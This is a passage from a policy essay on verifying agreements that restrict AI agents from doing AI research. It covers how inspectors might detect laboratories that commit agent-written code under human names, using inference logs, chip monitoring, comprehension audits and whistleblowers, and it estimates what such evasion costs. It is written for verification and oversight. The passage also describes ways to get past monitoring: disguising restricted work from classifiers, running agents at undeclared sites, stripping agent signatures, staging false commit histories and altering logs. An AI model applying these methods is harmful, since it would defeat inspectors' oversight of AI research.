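An agent running shortly before a commit is weak evidence that the agent wrote the committed code. In 25.0% of the sessions in SWE-chat, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code, debugging or Git operations. In another 33.9%, the person and the agent both contributed.

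The prompts are often the best way to tell permitted help from forbidden research. "Why does the loss jump at step 4,000?" is a request for help with Okafor's own experiment. "Find a method that cuts training compute and report the best one" hands the research to the agent. Many sessions will fall between these, and if an agreement doesn't define how much direction a person must provide, inspectors will argue over them.

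### Monitoring what models read and write

Inspectors can check an agent's work before it is committed. Scher proposes running classifiers on all model inputs and outputs on monitored chips, including prompts and tool use, to detect restricted research as it happens. If a restriction depends on authorship, this avoids the main difficulty with inspecting the repository, because the inspector already knows that a model wrote the output. The inspector must still judge whether the work was restricted and how far a person directed it.

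Many AI companies already run classifiers to detect prohibited uses of their models. Scher expects that adding AI research to those uses would be easy, but that proving to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything would be very hard. Users or models may also disguise the work so that a classifier labels it as permitted. Most of the coding in the logs may be permitted, so false alarms could outnumber real finds, as they can with flagged commits.

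### Monitoring what chips do

Chip-use monitoring relies on less revealing data. Scher suggests classifying workloads by features such as power draw, memory bandwidth use and the organisation running them. This may distinguish training from running an existing model, though Scher cautions that most realistic research restrictions would be harder to enforce this way. It suits restrictions based on authorship especially poorly, because a training run that Okafor starts draws the same power as an identical run that an agent starts.

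It is more useful for checking whether the other logs are complete. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors need to verify both that a laboratory's declared computing took place as described and that no other computing took place. For the first, inspectors could rerun random parts of a declared job on chips they trust and compare the results. For the second, they could measure power use, or intercept a sample of the data passing between chips, and look for activity that the declarations don't explain. A rerun might expose the false description if the laboratory declared the agent's weekend work as a routine product test. If the laboratory left that work out, its declared jobs might not account for all the chip-hours used.

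But Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, and warn that small uses could fall within the error margins of power sensors. Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 chips, which provide 600,000 chip-hours over a 60-hour weekend. Sixty trials on eight chips for ten hours each take 4,800 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the total. A sensor system accurate to 2% (an invented figure) could miss all of them. Baker and colleagues think that intercepting data between chips, or building security features into the chips, might work at this smaller scale.

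### Whether the agent ran where inspectors can look

All of this evidence depends on inspectors being able to trust the logs of the hardware the agent ran on. A laboratory that puts false names on commits might also edit or delete its inference logs, and inspectors currently have few technical means of ruling this out. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each piece of work, in a system that would prevent the owner from secretly discarding any certificates, but they think the security features of current chips are probably not robust enough for this. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about the next few years but rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

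Until then, inspectors can compare records from different systems. If the job scheduler shows sixty training runs between Friday and Monday but the inference log shows no activity that weekend, the laboratory needs to explain who or what submitted them. To hide the agent's work, the laboratory would have to alter the scheduler's records, the test results and the host's upload records consistently, which probably requires more people to take part. The check works less well if one team administers all of these systems.

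At a declared laboratory that uses only monitored chips, Okafor's commit would be one of many records of the work. The inspector could look for the same 300 lines in the inference log, the sixty trials in the scheduler and the agent's abandoned branch on the host.

Her government could instead run the agent at a site the inspectors don't know about and send her only the finished text. The declared laboratory's logs can then be complete and accurate but contain no record of the agent's run, because the prompts, tool calls and experiments are all at the other site. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher concludes that inference monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

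The laboratory still has to use the method, and a large training run would probably require the monitored chips. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for such runs for novel methods. Under an authorship-based restriction, finding one would not show a violation, because Okafor was allowed to invent it, but the inspector could ask for the experiments behind it. A person who finds a way to save a fifth of the compute normally tries it on small models first, and those trials should appear in the declared laboratory's job logs. If there are none, the laboratory has to explain how Okafor knew the method would work. She might have tested it before the agreement took effect, or found it in somebody else's unpublished paper. The inspector can't tell from the logs whether either happened, and would have to ask her.

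## What the named authors can explain, and who might report it

An inspector may find a new training method in Maria Okafor's name but no trace in the job logs of the experiments behind it. The obvious next step is to ask her how the method works and how she found it. A good explanation would be some evidence that she did the work. If she didn't, a colleague who knows that might tell the inspector more than she does.

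### The comprehension audit

In October, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) proposed a formal version of this conversation in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. This is meant to protect human oversight, since a laboratory could end up approving agents' work that none of its employees understands.

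The audit was designed to test whether a team understands its work, not to find out who wrote the code. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for it, however much of it an agent did. A team that used agents for everything and understood all of it would pass. Using the audit to detect false authorship therefore goes beyond its purpose, and parts of the design don't suit that use.

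The auditors would be technical experts who spend months inside the laboratory, with access to its code, documents and plans. They would select a contribution, meaning a meaningful unit of research such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe, which may include hundreds of commits. They might choose it at random, or because it is important or few people seem to have reviewed it. They would study it and prepare their questions before notifying the people responsible for it.

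The laboratory then proposes who will attend, and the auditors can require others to come. The meeting has to take place soon enough that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. If the meeting is delayed beyond that, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting takes place.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They need to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process thoroughly, and to know the results well. They aren't expected to explain a neural network's behaviour better than the rest of the field can. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.

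The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If they find even one critical gap, the contribution fails, and the release of every system that depends on it pauses until the team fills the gap.

Questions about process are probably the most useful to an inspector interested in authorship. If Okafor developed the method, she can usually say what she tried first, which result surprised her and why she dropped the alternatives. She could have read some of this in the agent's report, but the inspector can check her answers. For example, if she says she tried a floor of 0.05 in the second week, the job scheduler should have a record of that run.

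Two features of the design would have to change. A contribution passes if at least one contributor can answer each important question, so an inspector would need to question Okafor alone to prevent a colleague from answering for her. The audits are also meant to have no disciplinary consequences, and Bodkin and colleagues rely on this partly to discourage cheating. Under an agreement with criminal penalties, a failed audit could lead to prosecution, so engineers would have good reason to say as little as possible. Keeping the oversight audits separate from any investigation of authorship would be safer.

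### How many audits an inspector needs

Auditors can examine only some of a laboratory's work. Suppose that a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, and that auditors choose *n* contributions at random. If the results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find at least one failure with probability *P*, the auditors need

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

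audits, rounded up. For *f* = 25% and *P* = 99%, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = 16.01, so they need 17. Bodkin and colleagues give the same number and describe it as a modest quarterly budget. A failure rate of 10% requires 44 audits, and a rate of 5% requires 90.

However, *f* is the share of contributions that would fail, which is smaller than the share with a false author if some false authors can pass. If 10% of contributions are falsely attributed and half of their named authors fail, *f* is only 5%, and the auditors need 90 audits, compared with 44 if the test were perfect. Nobody has measured how many false authors would fail, so the half is an assumption.

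Honest authors can also fail an audit, which makes failures harder to interpret. The table applies the same assumptions to 90 audits, nine of them of falsely attributed work.

| Honest authors who fail | False authors failing | Honest authors failing | Chance that a failed author is false | Chance that a passing author is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4 | 53% | 6% |
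| 25% | 4.5 | 20 | 18% | 7% |

If 5% of honest authors fail, a fully compliant laboratory would also have a 99% chance of at least one failure in 90 audits. A failure would then be almost no evidence about compliance, although it would still matter for human oversight.

An inspector could instead compare failure rates for restricted and unrestricted work. If 5% of honest authors failed, the rates would be 9.5% for restricted work and 5% for unrestricted work. Detecting that difference would take roughly 520 audits of each kind of work, using the conventional 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level. If half of the restricted work had false authors, about 40 of each would be enough. Audits could therefore provide statistical evidence of widespread re-committing, but at lower rates they would mainly supply leads.

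The audits also take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, with about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. At two audits a week, the same two auditors would need 45 weeks to complete 90 audits. Nobody has run the pilot yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if it found no gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to detect the gaps.

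### What students can explain about code they submitted

The closest evidence on both kinds of error comes from programming courses. Before AI coding assistants were common, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students on an introductory course about programs they had just submitted, and about a third struggled to answer. In an exercise on loops, 65 students answered the questions and had programs that passed all the automatic tests, but 15 of them gave a wrong or irrelevant description of what their inner loop did.

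The same was true in a follow-up course for engineering students. *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023) reports that 27% of students with a working program failed at least one question about it, although the questions were deliberately simple.

Some of these students may have copied their code, but beginners can also reach a working program by guessing and adjusting. Research engineers should do much better, and students with more programming experience answered better in the 2021 study. But an auditor would ask Okafor much harder questions than what a loop does.

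*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which allowed AI. A language model examined 247 students on an operating systems course about their own submissions. Each student had 16 minutes to answer three typed questions about particular lines, and the questions became harder or easier depending on the answers. The model rated the student's understanding and, separately, whether the student discussed the code as its author would, with details that only someone who had worked on it would know.

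The system recorded authorship as "not established" in 9 of 83 sittings on the first exercise (11%), 7 of 162 on the second (4%) and 3 of 216 on the third (1%). These figures don't measure how accurate the ratings were, because nobody knew which students had written their own code. The rate might have fallen because more students understood their submissions, or only because they had got used to the examination.

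Two cases show why Sarne and colleagues rated understanding and authorship separately. One student's code looked strongly machine-generated, with the same pattern across four files and no traces of development, but the student explained it in detail, scored 92 out of 100 for understanding, and had their authorship rated "established". Another student couldn't explain a `break` statement in their own script, then said they hadn't written that line. They still scored 69 for understanding, but their authorship was rated "not established". An inspector who relied on code style could have accused the first student, who may well have written the code.

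A single interview is also a fairly unreliable measure. Students' scores on two exercises correlated at only 0.313, close to the 0.34 that human examiners obtained in another large course. The model gave nearly the same score when it regraded a transcript, so the variation came mostly from the questions, the answers and how well students knew each program. Five students appealed their oral results, and the teaching assistants upheld all five appeals.

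Students also prepare when they know an interview is coming. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a first programming course in which 96 students could use AI freely but had to explain each weekly assignment to a teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview, which counted for 70% of the assignment's grade.

Pasted text made up 68.1% of the characters students entered, up from 61.0% the previous year, when the course banned AI. Neither exam scores nor the time students spent on assignments changed significantly. Of 91 students who answered a question about their preparation, 45 said they spent more time on it as the term went on. They may have learned AI-written code well enough to explain it, but the course also switched to recorded lectures and classroom exercises, so the interviews may not be the only reason.

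### Passing without writing the code, and failing after writing it

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a workshop report from September, describes live questioning as robust to how a student produced the work. The report treats this as an advantage, which it is for a teacher who wants to know whether a student has learned something. But it is the main weakness for an inspector, who wants to know how Okafor produced the work.

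Okafor is an expert, and 300 lines is not much to study. If she implemented the agent's design from memory, she would probably explain it even better. AI can also help people understand a subject. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

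Short notice limits last-minute study, but someone could already have studied the code when she committed it. Okafor may have read it carefully just to make it work with the rest of the codebase. A pass is therefore weak evidence of authorship. In the table, even if no honest author fails, a pass lowers the chance of a false author only from 10% to about 5%.

The opposite error may become more common as people read less code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that human reviewers in open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. The drop could partly mean that reviewers used other methods, but it fits Selsam's description.

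Even if Okafor invented the method, an agent may have legally written the data loader and the testing code around it, and she may never have read either. She might not know how the method behaves when the loader returns an incomplete batch. If the audit is in October, she may also have forgotten why she chose a value in March. It would be fairer to ask her about her own 300 lines, within a few weeks of the commit, than about the whole system.

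Inspectors could measure these errors before relying on the audits. Some engineers would explain code they had been observed writing, and others would explain agent-written code they had been allowed to study. The auditors would not know which was which. A few dozen sessions would show whether experienced auditors can tell the difference at all. If they can't, inspectors should use the interviews only to collect claims they can check against the logs.

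### Does retyping teach the person anything?

Someone who retypes agent code might understand it better than someone who pastes it, but the little evidence available suggests that typing alone doesn't help much.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's summary, those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are about why code fails. Auditors might also find such questions useful, since finding out why a method failed is a large part of developing one.

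Many participants who had the assistant retyped its code. Goedecke, a blogger who examined the trial's results, says half of them did, and that they scored as low as those who pasted. Engineer's Codex, a software engineering site, similarly reports that the retypers were slower but did not do significantly better on the quiz. These are second-hand accounts of small groups within a trial of 52 people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the retypers may have differed from the others in experience or confidence.

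There is some evidence on the other side. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) cites earlier research in which learners benefited from typing over worked examples, and describes a teaching tool that makes users type over each line of AI code while showing explanations of the expressions. But worked examples are designed to teach, unlike an agent's training method, and the tool's explanations may matter more than the typing.

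Okafor would probably learn more from retyping than a beginner would, because she already knows what most of the lines do. But inspectors have no good reason to expect people who retype code to do much better in an audit than people who copy it.

### Each borrowed name may add a witness

Even if Okafor can explain the method well, she knows whether she found it. If she retyped it or copied it over, she is a witness to the violation, and so is the manager who asked her to do it. Each additional person whose name the laboratory uses may be another witness.

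The named engineers don't always have to know that agent-written code is being committed as theirs, because a laboratory could remove agent signatures automatically, as Claude Code's undercover mode did, or have an administrator commit code under somebody else's account. Inspectors could address the use of other people's accounts by regularly showing engineers the restricted commits in their names and having them confirm each one. The system that Sarne and colleagues built had a similar option for students who saw code that wasn't theirs, though no student used it. An engineer who found an unfamiliar training method under her name would be a very useful witness.

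Interviews are the simplest way to reach people who know about a violation. Scher notes a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher also suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. That would protect her from a foreign government, but if her own government ordered the violation, she would be answering in front of the people who want her to lie.

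The compliance attestations that Scher proposes would reach fewer people, and most signatories might sign honestly without knowing what another team was doing. To address re-committing, it would make more sense to have each named author of restricted work sign, because she can attest to her own code. A false signature would expose her personally, and refusing to sign would give the inspectors a reason to talk to her.

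Whistleblower channels let people report what they know without waiting for an interview. Scher takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme under the Dodd-Frank Act. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and it gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, along with anonymity and protection from retaliation. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

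Suppose each person who knows about the violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 10% with five people and 64% with fifty. The decisions are unlikely to be independent, though, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fears, and if the first person to complain loses her job, the others may keep quiet. Rewards for reporting may attract false reports, so inspectors would need to check an informant's story against the code and logs.

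### Companies and states

A company can threaten to fire or sue an employee, but she can usually leave, hire a lawyer and go to the authorities. A large reward might outweigh the damage to her career. If the company is evading the agreement without its government's knowledge, the authorities are also likely to want her evidence.

A state that supports the violation can do much more to keep people quiet. It can make reporting the project a crime by classifying it, stop researchers from leaving the country, and threaten their relatives. Rewards modelled on Dodd-Frank would also need a different source of money, because inspectors couldn't expect to collect a large fine from the state. The asylum offer becomes more important, but it helps only people who can get out of the country.

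The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long such silence can last. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian biotechnology organisation that secretly developed weapons the treaty banned. Tens of thousands of people worked for it, though many knew only their own part. Western governments were suspicious, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

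Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, was the first senior scientist to expose the programme from inside. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. American and British officials then pressed Moscow for an explanation, and their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

The visitors knew what to look for but still met with denials. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, describes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) how he helped conceal the work from them. He moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

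Biopreparat resembles re-committing in that permitted civilian work provided cover for forbidden work. The comparison may understate how much inspections could reveal, because the convention had no inspectors who could have interviewed Pasechnik years earlier. It may also suggest too many potential witnesses, since an AI laboratory could involve a few dozen trusted people rather than thousands, and none of them would need to handle anything as frightening as anthrax.

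Pasechnik's defection showed how much one well-placed person can reveal, and a state that learned from it would tell as few researchers as possible. But if the state wants everyone whose name it uses to commit the code knowingly and be able to explain it, telling fewer researchers leaves it with fewer names, and each person has more agent-written code to commit and study.

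## What re-committing costs in research speed

Re-committing slows research in four ways. People spend hours entering and studying the code. The code reaches the official repository some time after the agent finishes it. Each person can put their name on only as much work as one person could believably have done, which limits output. Agents also work less efficiently if they can't commit directly and build on each other's changes. Nobody has measured these effects in a laboratory that was evading a restriction, so any estimate has to combine evidence from ordinary software work with assumptions.

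### Retyping half a million lines

Labour is easiest to estimate for retyping, because it grows with the length of the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a sense of the scale. It describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and after 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest.

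Suppose people had to retype the result, and that it was as long as the original, with an average of 40 characters a line. At 260 characters a minute, the typing alone would take

535,496 × 40 / 260 ≈ 82,400 minutes ≈ 1,370 hours

Someone who types for eight hours a day manages 88 hours in 11 days, so the job would need 16 full-time typists.

The typing speed comes from *Programming Versus Natural Language* (Edwards, Leinonen and colleagues, 2020), which logged the keystrokes of students in introductory programming courses in Utah and Finland. The Utah students averaged 230 milliseconds between keystrokes in Python (about 260 characters a minute) and 181 milliseconds in English (about 330). The Finnish averages were 216 milliseconds for Java and 179 for Finnish. Code took 21% to 27% longer per character than prose. The 1,370 hours already include this difference, and at the students' English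 speed the total would be about 1,080.

Edwards and colleagues left out gaps longer than three-quarters of a second, so their averages exclude most pauses and overstate how fast someone would type over an eight-hour day. But the students were beginners composing their own programs, and an experienced engineer copying finished code may well type faster.

The length of the code is also uncertain. Sumner writes that the rewrite added more than a million lines, so assuming it was as long as the original code probably underestimates the amount of typing. The table changes one assumption at a time.

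| Assumption | Hours of typing | Typists needed for 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 535,496 lines, 40 characters a line, 260 characters a minute | 1,370 | 16 |
| 30 characters a line | 1,030 | 12 |
| Half the typing speed, to allow for pauses | 2,750 | 32 |
| One million lines | 2,560 | 30 |

Even the largest of these figures is less than the time needed to write the code by hand. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase well would have needed about a year, or 5,400 hours in total at 1,800 working hours each. If he spent 88 hours supervising the agents, they reduced the human labour by a factor of about 60. Adding 1,370 hours of retyping would lower that factor to 3.7, and retyping a million lines would lower it to 2. Retyping would use up between a quarter and a half of the labour the agents saved.

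Bun is an extreme case, because the agents had a working program to translate and a test suite with more than a million checks. Research code usually has neither, so agents would save less labour on it. Research code also takes more thought per line, so retyping it takes little time compared with the original work. Maria Okafor, for example, could retype her 300-line method in about 46 minutes.

Copy-over avoids the typing, but if an auditor might question the named authors, somebody still has to read the code closely enough to explain it. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines would take about 1,340 hours, almost as long as typing them. Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but he also relied on the tests and on other agents that reviewed every line. That is a sensible way to check a translation, but it would not prepare anyone for a comprehension audit of the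 whole program.

### Waiting for people to catch up

Sixteen typists could finish in 11 days only if they had the final code from the start. Bun's agents wrote their first version in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, after which 972 test files still failed. Typists who started on the third day would have copied a lot of code that the agents later changed. If the typists waited for the final version, the project would take 22 days instead of 11.

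The laboratory could shorten the wait by adding typists, but each one would be another potential witness. It could not realistically retype the code as fast as the agents wrote it. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take 200 typists to match under the same assumptions.

A delay slows research only when other work has to wait for the code. Suppose an agent needs two days to design, write and test an idea, and a person needs another day to commit the result to the official repository. If the next idea has to start from that repository, the laboratory finishes 10 ideas in 30 days instead of 15 ideas. If the agents can continue from their own copy, they can start the next idea while the person commits the last one, and the research loses very little time. The laboratory has to wait for the official version when it wants to use the code in a large training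 run on monitored chips, because inspectors may review the code for that run.

Keeping the agents in their own copy also slows the work. Sumner's agents made 6,778 commits in 11 days. In an early attempt, they shared one copy of the repository and interfered with each other's unfinished work, until he told them to use only Git commands that committed a specific file. The agents coordinated partly through frequent, direct commits. If a person had spent five minutes entering each commit, the project would have needed another 565 hours, and the agents would often have been idle.

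Entering only the finished code avoids that work, but the official history doesn't show why the agents made each change or what they had already tried. Later agents, and colleagues who don't know about the arrangement, would have less information when they changed the code again. Agents at a small hidden site may also have fewer chips for experiments. Neither loss has a reliable estimate.

### How much work one person can claim

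Even a laboratory with enough people to re-commit all of its agents' code would have to explain how its employees had produced so much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents could produce four times as much as the researchers did by hand, but that inspectors would become suspicious of anything above 1.25 times this human baseline. Only 1.25 / 4, or about 31%, of the agents' output could then pass as human work. If the researchers would otherwise have produced the baseline themselves, the agents could have added three times the baseline, but the laboratory can use only an extra 0.25 times the baseline, or about 8% of the potential gain.

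A real ceiling on output would depend on what inspectors knew about how much code humans normally produce. Anthropic has a useful baseline: the amount of code its engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold with the arrival of agents. If an agreement then barred agents from part of the research, output in that part should fall substantially, perhaps most of the way back to the old level. If it did not, inspectors would have good reason to question the laboratory.

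Permitted tools make the ceiling harder to set. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Autocompletion alone raised the number of changed lines by 228%, commits by 36% and pull requests by 11%. If an agreement allowed autocompletion, an honest engineer might change more than three times as many lines while opening only slightly more pull requests. Counting lines would make her look suspicious, so commits or pull requests would be a better measure, provided her team had not changed how it divides up its work.

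Developers also differ widely in how often they commit. Before adopting autocompletion, the least active quarter of developers in the study averaged 0.9 commits a week, and the most active quarter averaged 24.4. A single ceiling would be useless, so an inspector would have to compare Okafor with her own past work, even though a person's usual rate changes over time. Totals for a whole team would be steadier, because individuals' busy and quiet weeks partly cancel out.

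### The costs of each form

These delays are distributed differently in each of the three forms of re-committing. The table assumes that the agents can work in their own copy of the code until they finish.

| Cost | Retyping | Copy-over | Staged edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour of entering the code | High, and proportional to its length | Very low | Low if software does most of it, high if people do |
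| Labour of studying the code | Partly overlaps with the typing | Separate, and as high as the audits require | Separate, though people who prepare the edits by hand may learn something |
| Delay | Hours for a short method, weeks for a large program | Minutes | Potentially as long as a person would have needed to write the code |
| Limit on plausible output | Applies | Applies, and large commits attract attention | Applies |
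| Lost agent efficiency | Missing history | Missing history | False history, which may mislead later agents and colleagues |

Delay could be the biggest drawback of staged edits. The hosting service records when each change arrives, so a false history is believable only if the changes arrive at a human pace. If Okafor would have needed three weeks to develop the method herself, a convincing series of edits might also have to be spread over about three weeks, however little work each edit requires. The laboratory could use the method elsewhere in the meantime, but not in work that has to come from the official repository.

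How much labour staging needs depends on how much of the process software can do, which is an open question. If software can do nearly all of it, staging takes almost as little labour as copy-over. Better tools could therefore weaken an agreement that relies on evasion being tedious.

### How much faster the research still goes

The labour cost can be combined with the speed of the agents in a simple formula:

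S = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s + cL)

Here *S* is how many times faster the research goes than without agents, and *c* is the share of research time that people originally spent on coding. Coding goes *s* times faster with agents, and *L* is the labour that re-committing adds, as a share of the original coding time.

Suppose a project takes 100 days without agents, and coding accounts for half of them, so *c* = 0.5. With *s* = 10, the coding takes five days instead of 50. The other 50 days don't change, so the project takes 55 days and *S* is 100 / 55, or 1.82. If entering and studying the code takes a fifth as long as writing it without agents, *L* is 0.2. Re-committing then adds ten days, for a total of 65, and *S* falls to 1.54, which removes about a third of the gain in speed.

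The effect on coding alone is larger. The laboratory's coding, which took 50 days without agents, now takes 15 days instead of 5, so the speed-up falls from 10 times to 3.3 times. In general, the remaining speed-up of coding is 1 / (1/s + L). However fast the agents become, the work people still do by hand keeps the speed-up from exceeding 1/L, which is five in this example.

The table gives *S* for other values, with *s* fixed at 10.

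| Coding's share of research time | L = 0 | L = 0.05 | L = 0.2 | L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 2.76 | 2.11 | 1.43 |

*L* may be close to zero when people copy the code over without studying it much. Retyping Bun would take 1,370 hours, about a quarter of the 5,400 that Sumner's estimate implies for writing it by hand, so *L* would be about 0.25. Re-committing stops saving time only when *L* reaches 1 − 1/s, or 0.9 in these examples, where entering and studying the code would take nearly as long as writing it by hand.

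### What studies and laboratories have measured

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a 28-month study of 802 developers at one software company, gives an idea of how much agents speed up ordinary software work. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

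Some of that rise may have had other causes. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, attributes a factor of 1.46 to AI. Two stricter methods gave only 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect, although the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest, so other companies may gain less.

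These factors correspond to *S* rather than *s* because they cover everything a developer does between one pull request and the next. With *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, the formula gives 1.82, which is within the range from 1.46 to 2.09, so those values are a reasonable guess for software work. But many other combinations would fit equally well, and the factors are based on pull requests, not research results.

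The same company also shows how human work becomes the bottleneck. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by using automated reviewers, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. A laboratory that re-commits agent code can't rely on automated reviewers so easily, because it needs people who can plausibly claim the work.

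Counting lines or commits also overstates how much more work developers finish with AI. With all the tools they studied, from autocompletion to autonomous agents, Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers changed 17.3 times as many lines and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code. Retyping time depends on the number of lines, so if an agent uses twice as many as a person would for the same method, retyping takes twice as long without improving the research.

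Evidence from AI laboratories is more relevant but harder to check. Merged code at Anthropic increased eightfold, but the company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. In the formula, a researcher who works 1.82 times as fast also produces 1.82 times as much code. If code output rose eightfold, then either research sped up by much more than 1.82 times or each result now comes with more code. The results from Demirer and colleagues suggest that extra code per result explains a good part of the increase.

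Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, has tried to estimate researchers' gain from the eightfold figure. Under standard economic assumptions, the gain from coding agents at Anthropic is more than twofold in all of his models. This assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. Kwa says the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

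*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But an agent's workday can include failed attempts and experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, so the figure doesn't mean research goes four times as fast. OpenAI also says researchers often run several agents at once. Under a restriction, each session could produce code that somebody would have to enter and learn.

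OpenAI's data also suggest that *c* should include running experiments as well as coding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents increasingly wrote code and ran experiments between January and August 2026, but rarely did high-level planning. Broadening *c* in this way would raise *S*, and it might lower *L*, since nobody has to retype an experiment. None of these sources measures how researchers at a leading laboratory divide their time, so *c* = 0.5 remains an assumption.

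### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't include the limit on plausible output, which may be the tighter constraint. In the main example, the laboratory could do research 1.54 times as fast after accounting for the labour of re-committing. If code output rises in proportion to research speed and inspectors would question anything above 1.25 times the baseline, the laboratory has to stop at 1.25. With *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, labour is the tighter limit only when *L* is above 0.5, so the output limit would usually matter more for copy-over.

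The formula also omits any loss of agent efficiency, unless *s* already allows for it. If working in a separate copy reduced *s* from 10 to 5, *S* would fall from 1.54 to 1.43. The formula also assumes that people can't substitute coding for other work. But when code takes less time to write, researchers may try more variants and spend less time deciding which ones are promising.

Economists describe this kind of trade with an elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is zero if a task always needs its inputs in fixed proportions and higher if one input can replace another. The formula then becomes

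S = ((1 − c) + c(1/s + L)<sup>1−σ</sup>)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

and setting σ to zero gives the original version. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-produced output and the human effort at the next stage of software production. If the same value applied to coding and the rest of research, *S* would be 2.03 without the added labour and 1.60 with it, compared with 1.82 and 1.54. The simple formula is therefore slightly pessimistic about agents, but the cost of re-committing is of a similar size.

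Finally, the formula measures people's working time, not calendar time. Training runs take the same time whoever wrote the code. If a project spends half its calendar time waiting for chips, a speed-up of 1.82 in the other half makes the whole project only 1.29 times as fast, and a speed-up of 1.54 makes it 1.21 times as fast. Re-committing then slows the laboratory less in absolute terms, because the agents were speeding it up less to begin with.

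## Does the cost limit what the evasion is worth?

Since re-committing takes up people's time and limits how much agent work a laboratory can use, the cost might make evasion too unrewarding to worry about. The argument runs as follows:

1. Evading an authorship-based restriction is valuable because agents do research faster than people.
2. Convincing re-committing takes human time, or limits output to what people could believably have produced.
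3. Both costs grow with the amount of agent work.
4. So the laboratory keeps only part of the advantage.

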